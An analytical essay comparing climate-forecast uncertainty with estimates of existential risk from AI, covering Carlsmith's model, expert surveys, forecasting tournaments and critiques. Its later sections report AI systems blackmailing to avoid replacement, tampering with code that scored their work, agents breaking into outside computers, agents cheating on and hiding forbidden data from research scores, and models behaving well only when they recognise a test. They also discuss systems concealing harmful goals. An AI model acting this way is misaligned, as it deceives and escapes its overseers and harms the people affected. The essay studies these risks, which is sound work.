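The climate economists relied on expert forecasts, which are the same sort of evidence as a survey of experts about AI. Their experts had long records of population and growth to work from, but no record of past forecasts shows how far to trust them over 280 years.

Discounting limits how much these errors affect the result. At 2%, a dollar of damage in 2300 counts for 0.4 cents today, so a mistake about the 23rd century matters little. Discounting reduces the effect of errors less if people stay poor. With growth of 0.17% and the values of $\rho$ and $\eta$ that Rennert and colleagues use, the formula gives a rate of about 0.4%, and the same dollar counts for about 30 cents. Longtermists who refuse to discount the welfare of future people lose much of this protection against errors, so they have less reason to ignore how bad the distant forecasts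 are.

### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, even if the temperature stops rising. For instance, as the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks to where the air is warmer, so it melts faster. UNEP warns that each additional fraction of a degree increases the risk of irreversible damage to ice sheets, frozen ground, ocean currents and coral reefs.

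Scientists understand many of these mechanisms but cannot say when they will become dominant. At the current warming rate of 0.02°C a year, an uncertainty of 1°C in a threshold means an uncertainty of 50 years in when it will be crossed. An ice sheet also responds so slowly that it could pass its threshold decades before anyone could be sure it had.

A system close to a threshold usually recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so researchers look for slowing recovery as an early warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ocean current recovered from 50% of any disturbance within a year at the start of a 50-year record, and from 40% at the end. If the decline continues in a straight line, recovery will stop 200 years after the record ends. If the final figure was really 30%, it will stop after 75 years. An error of 10 percentage points therefore moves the date by 125 years, and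 the decline may not follow a straight line.

Smooth damage functions leave out such jumps. If 3°C of warming had a 20% chance of triggering a change that cost 10% of the world's income, the expected loss would rise by two percentage points, about as much as the whole loss that recent studies assume for 2.5°C. Both the probability and the size of the loss would have to come largely from expert judgement, because the collapse of a particular ocean current, like an AI catastrophe, is a single event.

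### Deep uncertainty and the value of the models

Uncertainty is deep when experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. Climate sensitivity is still uncertain, but no longer deeply so in its central range, because the IPCC was able to agree on that range. The damage from 4°C of warming is deeply uncertain. Emissions are a borderline case, since Rennert and colleagues assign probabilities to them but Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to.

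In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013) and *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2017), the economist Robert Pindyck argued that modellers using integrated assessment models can get almost any social cost of carbon by choosing the discount rate and other inputs. He considered the models' damage functions arbitrary, with no basis in theory or data at high temperatures. He also thought the models were useless for assessing a catastrophic outcome, which he saw as the main reason to worry. He concluded that their precise results gave officials a false impression of knowledge.

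Defenders of the models replied that officials who regulate power plants have to weigh costs against benefits somehow. Without a model, officials still make assumptions about damage and discounting, but nobody else can inspect those assumptions. Modellers have also answered some of the criticism by improving their work. Rennert and colleagues replaced old damage functions with ones based on recent studies and carried the uncertainty in each step through to the final range. These changes address the criticism about false precision better than the one about catastrophes, because the range of $44 to $413 includes only the kinds of harm the modellers put in.

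Pindyck still supported a carbon tax. To set its level, he proposed asking experts how likely a very large economic loss was and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent it. Longtermists rely on the same kind of expert probabilities when they argue for spending on AI safety.

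## The contested assumptions in estimates of existential risk from AI

Experts rely on judgement to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, because they cannot count past ones and have no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk. The range of 1 to 10% that Greaves and MacAskill report from experts therefore consists of credences, or degrees of belief. Researchers arrive at such figures mainly by dividing the catastrophe into steps and judging how likely each one is, or by asking many people for a figure and combining the answers.

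### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a leading example of the first method. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. He considered one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems with faulty goals permanently take power from humanity by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

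The probabilities below are Carlsmith's. Each assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
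| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith took the first figure from his own forecast of AI progress, which he did not defend in the report, but he gave arguments for the others. He put the third step at only 40% partly because developers have reasons not to release a system they cannot trust, and because he expected tests to reveal many faults in advance. He put the fourth at 65% partly because he doubted that countries would coordinate, citing climate change as an example. On the fifth, he considered $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, very far from the loss of all human power.

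Modest changes to the steps' probabilities have a large effect on the result. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives a product of 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures for the steps gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He also said that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

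In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. Probabilities of 75%, 92%, 46%, 75%, 46% and 95% would multiply to just over 10%. It would be hard to find evidence that the third step has a probability of 46% rather than 40%, yet a few differences of that size double the estimated risk.

### Objections to multiplying the steps

People who multiply probabilities may underestimate how much each step should change their view of the next. When five steps each have a 50% chance, the chance of all five is about 3% if they are independent, but 50% if either all of them happen or none do. Carlsmith correctly used conditional probabilities, but he warned that it is hard to properly imagine that the earlier steps have come true. Someone judging the fifth step has to picture a world in which AI systems have already done $1 trillion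 of damage despite everyone's precautions.

The result can also depend on the number of steps. Forecasters are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so a longer list tends to produce a lower probability. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and 20 give 12%. There is no single correct list. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds a separate precondition, that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation because, as he acknowledged, he was already used to thinking in terms of the six steps. But a forecaster who uses fewer steps may overlook something that has to happen.

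A catastrophe could happen even if some of the steps don't. For example, developers might release a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treated the product of his probabilities as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and said he would add a percentage point or two for the other routes. He left out other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using AI to seize power.

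Those objections mostly suggest that the product is too low, but it may also be too high. Carlsmith suspected that detailed visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways nobody discussed. He also noted that most of the people he talked to about AI risk were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates objects to using a single probability for each step. As an invented example, suppose that a catastrophe requires three independent steps, and that the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, so the average risk is 12.5%. But in seven of the eight possible cases, at least one step has a probability of 10%, so the risk is at most 8.1%. The average is higher because in the remaining case all three steps are likely and the risk is 73%. Allowing for this uncertainty, Bates put his best estimate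 of the risk from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%.

This is a good reason to report more than the average, but it doesn't show that the average is wrong. Someone who has to act without knowing which case they are in should still use 12.5% to calculate an expected value. Bates's approach is more useful for deciding what to study, because research showing that one of the steps is unlikely would remove most of the worry.

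Economists also multiply uncertain steps when they estimate the social cost of carbon. Those steps are correlated too, because economic growth raises emissions and helps people pay to adapt. But physical laws support one of the economists' steps and none of Carlsmith's.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2023, a team surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked them several differently worded questions about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of one, which asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Among the 1,321 who answered it, the median was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%.

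According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. For the question with the 51.4% figure, the median estimate was therefore at least 10%, compared with the 5% above.

The 5% matches Carlsmith's original estimate, but the two figures measure different things. The survey question had no end date and covered any way in which AI might cause the outcome, whereas Carlsmith considered only one way, and only up to 2070. The researchers surveyed also did not explain how they reached their answers, and those who chose to reply may have been more worried than those who did not.

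The result also depends on who answers. The 2026 study asked a similar question of the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was in the band from 40% to 60%. People who attend such an event are not a typical sample. However, the wording differed slightly and AI had advanced considerably since the earlier survey, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the choice of audience.

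### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants from June to October 2022 to find out whether people would still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, which a survey does not show. Some participants were specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people who had accurately forecast events up to about two years ahead.

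Participants forecast answers to 172 questions, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other, and could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts on such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the results for all causes combined. The figures for AI come from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor.

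| Median probability by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| A catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The AI specialists' median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters' median. The specialists disagreed even more among themselves. A quarter gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. These estimates cover only extinction, so they exclude a world in which people survive under the permanent control of AI.

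Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument did not materially change either side's views. They note that this would be puzzling if the participants had been carefully weighing the same evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views once they no longer expect to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. In support of the second explanation, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts over the long term but not over the short term. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-term forecasts would be.

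Participants discussing the results online suggested a simpler explanation, that a better format might have changed more minds. They had argued in written threads with mostly anonymous teammates, reading up on each topic took hours, and replies often arrived after they had forgotten the details. About half the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Forecasters who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. This could be because AI might help someone make a weapon, but the forecasts may also partly measure how dangerous people think the world is in general. The choice of specialists matters too. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement.

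The organisers also surveyed members of the public. People who answered in odds, such as one in a million, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The examples in the question may have contributed to this difference. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would have been less affected by the form of the question, because most specialists already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

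### Whether short-term accuracy shows whom to trust

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts.

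Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the specialists had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that AI systems achieved, and the superforecasters 9%, 7% and 20%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which the specialists had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

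Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the specialists had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from the specialists and 0.32 million from the superforecasters.

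In these examples, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better forecasts of AI may therefore reflect a tendency among specialists to expect rapid progress in their own field.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

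Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of each long-term risk, so it did not identify whose long-term estimates to trust. Some long-term estimates may still be better than others, since 38 questions may be too few to reveal a difference and most were not about catastrophes. More answers are due in 2030. Anyone who gave a low risk estimate because they expected slow AI progress already has a reason to raise it, whatever their overall accuracy.

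### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities like these. They accept that a company or an academic may find such forecasts useful, but a government has to justify limits on people's freedom to those who disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability.

The first method is to count how often something has happened in similar cases, called a reference class. Forecasters have compared extinction by AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. None of these helps to show whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the difficulty of choosing a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", because even car insurers have to decide which drivers count as similar. They suggest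 that the choice might change an estimate by 20% for car accidents, but could change it almost without limit for AI.

The second is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers do this for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can estimate how often much larger ones occur. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and destroy harvests worldwide. There is no such theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but this assumption is far less secure than the physics of impacts, and it can't be used to estimate whether people would lose control.

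The third is to trust a forecaster with a good record. Here they point out that ordinary scores hardly penalise someone who exaggerates very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another knows it too but never gives a figure below $\epsilon = 1\%$. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, and the difference in score on those events is tiny. The number of forecasts needed to identify the better forecaster is roughly

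$$N \sim \frac{1}{\epsilon^4} = 10^8$$

on the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy. On another common measure, the Brier score, it is about $10^{12}$.

The difficulty is smaller if we look only at forecasts of rare events. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 500 independent events and none of them happens, we can be fairly sure that the figures were too high, because if they were right, the chance of that result would be only $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%. Still, a good record on rare floods and bank failures would not show that someone is good at judging AI unless we knew that the events were similar enough, which is again the problem of the reference class.

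Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to join a forecasting tournament about it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not examine reasons why the figures might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict AI must justify their own estimates first.

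### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

A reader replied under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that uncertainty about the risk weakens arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know what would increase it. They advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader answered that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

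Another reply is that people cannot avoid acting on some view of the risk. Carlsmith argues that our actions often amount to bets about the future even when we make no explicit forecast. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would cut the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is betting that the risk is below 0.1%, whether or not it publishes a figure.

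This means that Narayanan and Kapoor need a reason to treat the risk as low when they reject costly restrictions, and the lack of a good estimate is not such a reason. Their point about legitimacy is harder to answer, because citizens may fairly ask for more than a guess before a government restricts what they do.

The same standard would exclude some of the reasoning behind climate policy. Economists have no reference class for a modern economy at 5°C of warming, and Pindyck's proposal to set a carbon tax by asking experts about extreme losses relies on the kind of judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. A government could still defend a carbon tax by pointing to the harm already observed from warming, but the harm that AI has already done would probably justify milder rules than the fear of extinction does.

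The baseline, or what would happen without deliberate mitigation, is uncertain for both climate change and AI, though it is easier to compare a tonne of carbon dioxide with its alternatives than to separate making AI safe from making it useful. A second reader commenting on the essay argued that only climate change has a clear baseline. On this view, nobody cuts emissions for their own benefit, so we can imagine a world without mitigation, but companies want their AI systems to do as they are told, so some safety work is part of making a good product. This overstates the contrast, because firms now build solar farms because they are cheap, and the dispute over the highest emissions scenario was about what would happen without climate policy.

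### The dispute over power-seeking

Carlsmith's third and fourth steps depend largely on an idea called instrumental convergence. Power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals might all seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one:

1. Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
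2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek power.
3. They would be likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its own.

The first claim is easy to accept, but the argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system might similarly value power without being willing to sacrifice humanity to get it.

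Defenders of the third claim point to systems that learned the wrong goal in training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple and that none of their failures came close to what a catastrophe would require. Language models have learned from a vast range of human writing, and they usually understand what an instruction is meant to achieve. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

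Other defenders use mathematics. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain kind of model, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes make it best for an agent to keep its options open. Suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is being switched off. If we shuffle the rewards among the states at random, being switched off has the highest reward in only one case out of four, so the agent has a reason to avoid it in the other three.

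Thorstad objects that the result depends on how we count the states. If we replace the single "off" state with 97 harmless ones, in which the agent does nothing but count different sheep, then 97% of the shuffles favour counting sheep. If the theorem predicts behaviour, developers could apparently make AI safe by adding harmless states. But if a sensible agent would treat all these states alike, we can't learn much about what it would do by counting them. He also objects that developers don't assign rewards at random. Most ways of shuffling a kind person's values would make them a criminal, but it doesn't follow that they were lucky to turn out kind.

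Thorstad cites two other philosophers with related doubts. Dmitri Gallow argues that without more specific assumptions about what AI systems want, nobody can show that they would seek power in a harmful way. Disempowering people might even reduce an AI system's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. Adam Bales distinguishes several meanings of "disempowerment" and argues that many of them describe outcomes far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

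These criticisms show that a popular argument is incomplete, but they do not show that AI systems will be safe. Carlsmith's fourth step also requires less than Thorstad's third claim, because only some of the systems in use need to seek power harmfully. If developers release thousands of different systems, a rare tendency may still appear in at least one of them. That system would then have to overcome people and all the other AI systems, which makes the fifth step less likely. Halving the third and fourth probabilities in response to Thorstad's criticisms would reduce Carlsmith's result from 5.1% to 1.3%.

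### Evidence from existing AI systems

Researchers can observe some of the steps that would lead to an AI catastrophe. They can measure what AI systems are able to do and check whether the systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend. There are no data yet on the catastrophe itself or on systems able to cause one, because neither exists, and critics sometimes claim for this reason that there can be no data about dangerous AI.

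By 2025, such behaviour had also appeared in more complex systems. In experiments that Anthropic reported that year, language models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional workplace when they faced replacement. Some systems cheated on programming tasks by tampering with the code that scored their work. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into the computers of outside organisations during security tests. Hundreds of agents took part in one break-in. METR investigated it and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

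These cases weaken Thorstad's reply about language models. A system that can explain why an action is wrong may still take it in other circumstances, so GPT-4o's answer about tumours is poor evidence of how an agent will behave when given a task. They also show that faulty goals can cause harm outside a laboratory.

These incidents are much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. The experimenters had designed the blackmail scenario to provoke bad behaviour, and the agents in the security tests already had the job of attacking computers. The damage was tiny compared with the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth step. People detected the break-ins, and both companies then paused some of their work. Carlsmith had predicted that early failures would prompt such corrections, which he counted as a reason to doubt that later failures would grow into a catastrophe.

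Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much these incidents should change the risk estimate. If they were twice as likely if Carlsmith's third step is true as if it is false, the odds on that step would rise from 40:60 to 80:60, a probability of 57%, and the overall risk would rise from 5.1% to 7.3%. Even if the incidents proved the third step, the risk would be only 12.8%, unless they also changed the probabilities of the other steps. They might well change the probability of the fourth step, which also depends on how AI systems behave, but they provide little information on whether a large failure would become a permanent loss of human power.

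### Extreme warming and extreme AI failures

Climate scientists also have to extrapolate from milder warming to extreme warming. But both are measured on the same temperature scale, and the process that caused the warming so far will cause more of it. Scientists can check their estimates against ancient climates, some much warmer than today's.

AI incidents cannot be placed on a scale like global temperature. A planet that has warmed by 2°C is partway to 5°C, but an AI system that breaks into ten companies is not necessarily closer to controlling the world than one that breaks into one. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues that extending a trend, as astronomers do with asteroids, would not work for the deaths or financial losses from AI failures. There have been too few deaths for a good trend line, and any line would probably imply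 a very low risk of extinction. It would also be based on present technology, while people are worried about future systems.

Researchers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth from the frequency of smaller impacts, because the same physics applies to both. With AI, however, more capable systems may fail in new ways, and people may learn to control them better. A low estimate of extinction risk extrapolated from past AI incidents would therefore not be reassuring, and a sudden run of incidents would not prove that extinction was likely.

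The data on AI could also mislead in a way that climate data cannot. As Carlsmith points out, a system with harmful long-term goals might behave well for years because it would gain more by waiting than by revealing itself. A long record of good behaviour would then look the same whether the system was safe or dangerous. Researchers could tell the difference if they could read a system's goals from its internal workings, but Thorstad notes that even current systems are still hard to interpret.

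If AI improves gradually and dangerous systems fail visibly before they are powerful enough to overcome human control, researchers could study failures of increasing severity and learn which safeguards stop them. Estimates of the risk would then have some of the observational support that climate scientists get from each additional fraction of a degree of warming. If the first serious failure is irreversible, or if the systems hide their faults until such a failure occurs, researchers will get the most important evidence too late to use it.

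## Predicting what an intervention will change

Anyone deciding whether to pay for climate mitigation or AI safety needs to know what the money will change, and a good forecast of the harm may not help with that. Seismologists can estimate the chance of a large earthquake on a known fault over the next 30 years, but nobody knows how to lower that chance. Conversely, drivers cannot predict whether they will crash, but wearing a seat belt roughly halves their risk of dying if they do.

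In his Manifund funding proposal, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, David Rhys Bernard distinguishes "state" forecasts from "impact" forecasts. A state forecast predicts what the world will be like, while an impact forecast predicts the difference between what happens if we take some action and what happens if we don't. Bernard notes that most forecasting research concerns states, although impacts matter more to people trying to improve the world.

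An impact forecast can be more accurate than the two state forecasts it compares, because errors common to both cancel. If each state forecast has a typical error of $\sigma$, and the two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error in the difference is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With a correlation of 0.99, that is only $0.14\sigma$. Climate scientists benefit from this. They cannot predict the temperature in 2100 to within a degree, but the warming from one more tonne of carbon dioxide hardly depends on that temperature.

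For an AI catastrophe, less of the error cancels. Let $p$ be the probability of the catastrophe without the intervention, and let $e$ be the share of such catastrophes that the intervention prevents. The probability then falls by

$$\Delta p = e\,p$$

so any uncertainty about $p$ carries over in full. The same intervention achieves 100 times as much if the risk is 10% as it does if the risk is 0.1%. Someone who knew $e$ for two safety programmes could still say which was better without knowing $p$ at all. They would need $p$ to decide whether either was worth more than malaria nets.

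### One million tonnes of carbon dioxide

Suppose a policy keeps one million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air, about what 200,000 cars emit in a year. On the IPCC's figure of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the policy avoids

$$0.45 \times \frac{10^6}{10^{12}} = 0.45 \times 10^{-6}\ {}^{\circ}\text{C}$$

or 0.45 millionths of a degree. The IPCC's likely range for warming per tonne makes that 0.27 to 0.63 millionths. No network of thermometers could detect so small a change. Scientists can still calculate it because the relationship is nearly linear, and they have observed the warming from emissions more than a million times as large.

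This is the effect of actually keeping a million tonnes out of the air. A government controls that amount only indirectly, through a tax or a subsidy, so it has to predict how people will respond.

### Whether climate policies cut emissions

Governments put a price on carbon either by taxing emissions or by making firms buy permits for them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2024) combined studies of 21 such schemes and found that at least 17 had reduced emissions. The statistically significant reductions ranged from 5 to 21%, or 4 to 15% after a correction for researchers' tendency to publish studies that find an effect.

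Carbon prices therefore usually reduce emissions, but the size of the reduction varies about fourfold. Each study also had to estimate what firms would have emitted without the price, often by comparing them with similar firms that did not have to pay it. A planner who applies these results to a new scheme has to assume that firms in another country, facing a different price, will respond similarly.

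Some of the emissions cut at home may reappear abroad, because factories move or foreign competitors sell more. Economists call this leakage. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected estimates from 25 studies, which typically put leakage at 5 to 25% of the domestic reduction. At those rates, cutting domestic emissions by one million tonnes would cut global emissions by 750,000 to 950,000 tonnes and avoid 0.34 to 0.43 millionths of a degree of warming, using the IPCC's central figure. Most of the leakage estimates are predictions from economic models rather than measurements.

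Carbon credits show how badly we can mispredict what an intervention will change. A firm that buys a credit pays someone else to avoid a tonne of emissions. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst et al., 2024) estimated that less than 16% of the credits from the projects it examined represented real reductions. It found no statistically significant reduction from wind farms, which is what we would expect if developers would have built them anyway. The error was in predicting what people would have done without the money, not in the physics.

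The last step is to value the avoided warming. Rennert and colleagues' estimate of the social cost of carbon values a real reduction of a million tonnes of CO2 at $185 million, with a range from $44 million to $413 million. That range already includes the uncertainty about warming per tonne, so multiplying it by a separate range for warming per tonne would count that uncertainty twice.

### Training AI systems not to deceive

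Researchers can measure the effects of some AI safety methods too. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) tried to stop OpenAI's o3 from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information the user needed. They trained the model to consult and reason about a set of principles against such behaviour before acting. In tests on situations unlike those in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

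In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) covered more kinds of misbehaviour. They had AI agents, built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, invent training methods against ten faults, including deception, flattery and seeking power. Deception meant stating something under pressure that the model knows to be false. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small language model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to two days.

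The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved on each test,

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

so raising a model's honesty from 60% to 80% would count as 0.5. The agents had to improve three to five tests at once. Chen and colleagues combined the results by taking their geometric mean, which drops to zero if any one test shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

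For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the chosen methods did better than no training for almost every fault. But when the agents worked with only one test, their methods did not generalise.

This is good evidence that training reduces these faults, at least in the models tested. Most of the experiments used models with between two and seven billion parameters, far smaller than the systems longtermists worry about. The reported scores are also somewhat inflated, because each winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts and some of its lead will have been luck. Some of the agents cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, or by hiding the use of forbidden data.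 Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which they detected cheating.

Researchers already know how to measure some faults in AI systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on making AI safe also includes vaguer tasks, which are hard to check. AI agents doing that research could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe system was safe.

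### Models that pass the test

A method can stop a model from behaving badly in tests while leaving it prone to behave badly in other situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on a mixture of helpful answers and computer code with hidden security flaws. Earlier work had found that training on the flawed code alone makes a model misbehave much more widely, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Mixing in good answers seemed to prevent this. Even when 90% of the mixture was flawed code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

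The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers like code. With only 20% flawed code in the mixture, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2%. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no bad answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were bad. Training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations after the flawed code did not solve the problem either.

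Dubiński and colleagues still think such methods may be useful, because they often reduce bad behaviour even when the prompt resembles the training data. But a developer who had run only the standard tests would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

Models may also behave better in a test because they recognise it as one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. For each model, a simple classifier could use this activity to pick out the test prompt from a pair of one test and one ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time. The classifier may have relied on differences in style that the models never act on, so this result alone does not show that they change their behaviour.

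According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing a model's reasoning about tests changed how often it took covert actions. Some of the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have happened because the model noticed it was being tested.

Counting how often a model mentions a test is a poor way to check for this. The same paper reports figures from the UK government's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When researchers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 raised the possibility unprompted in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3%.

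Recognition matters more when it is common. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.4% of tests overall but never in a test that it recognises. If it recognises 45.5% of them, its rate in the rest is 0.4 / 0.545, or about 0.7%, which is still low. If it recognises 99%, its rate in the rest is 40%, even though the overall test result is the same.

### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

Even perfect tests would not tell us how far a safety method lowers the probability of catastrophe. Let $q$ be the rate of covert actions per task, $c$ the chance that a covert action leads to catastrophe, and $N$ the number of tasks that AI systems carry out. If the tasks are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

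$$P = 1 - (1 - qc)^N \approx 1 - e^{-qcN}$$

The table shows what happens when training cuts $q$ from 13% to 0.4%. Its first column gives invented values for $cN$, the expected number of catastrophes if every task involved a covert action.

| $cN$ | Probability before training | Probability after training | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.013% | 0.0004% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.4% | 12 |
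| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 98% | 2 |

An intervention with the same measured success could remove most of a large risk, nearly all of a tiny one, or almost none of a risk so high that catastrophe is nearly certain with or without it. Nobody has measured $c$. The formula also assumes that covert actions are independent, but thousands of copies of one model would share its faults and might all fail together.

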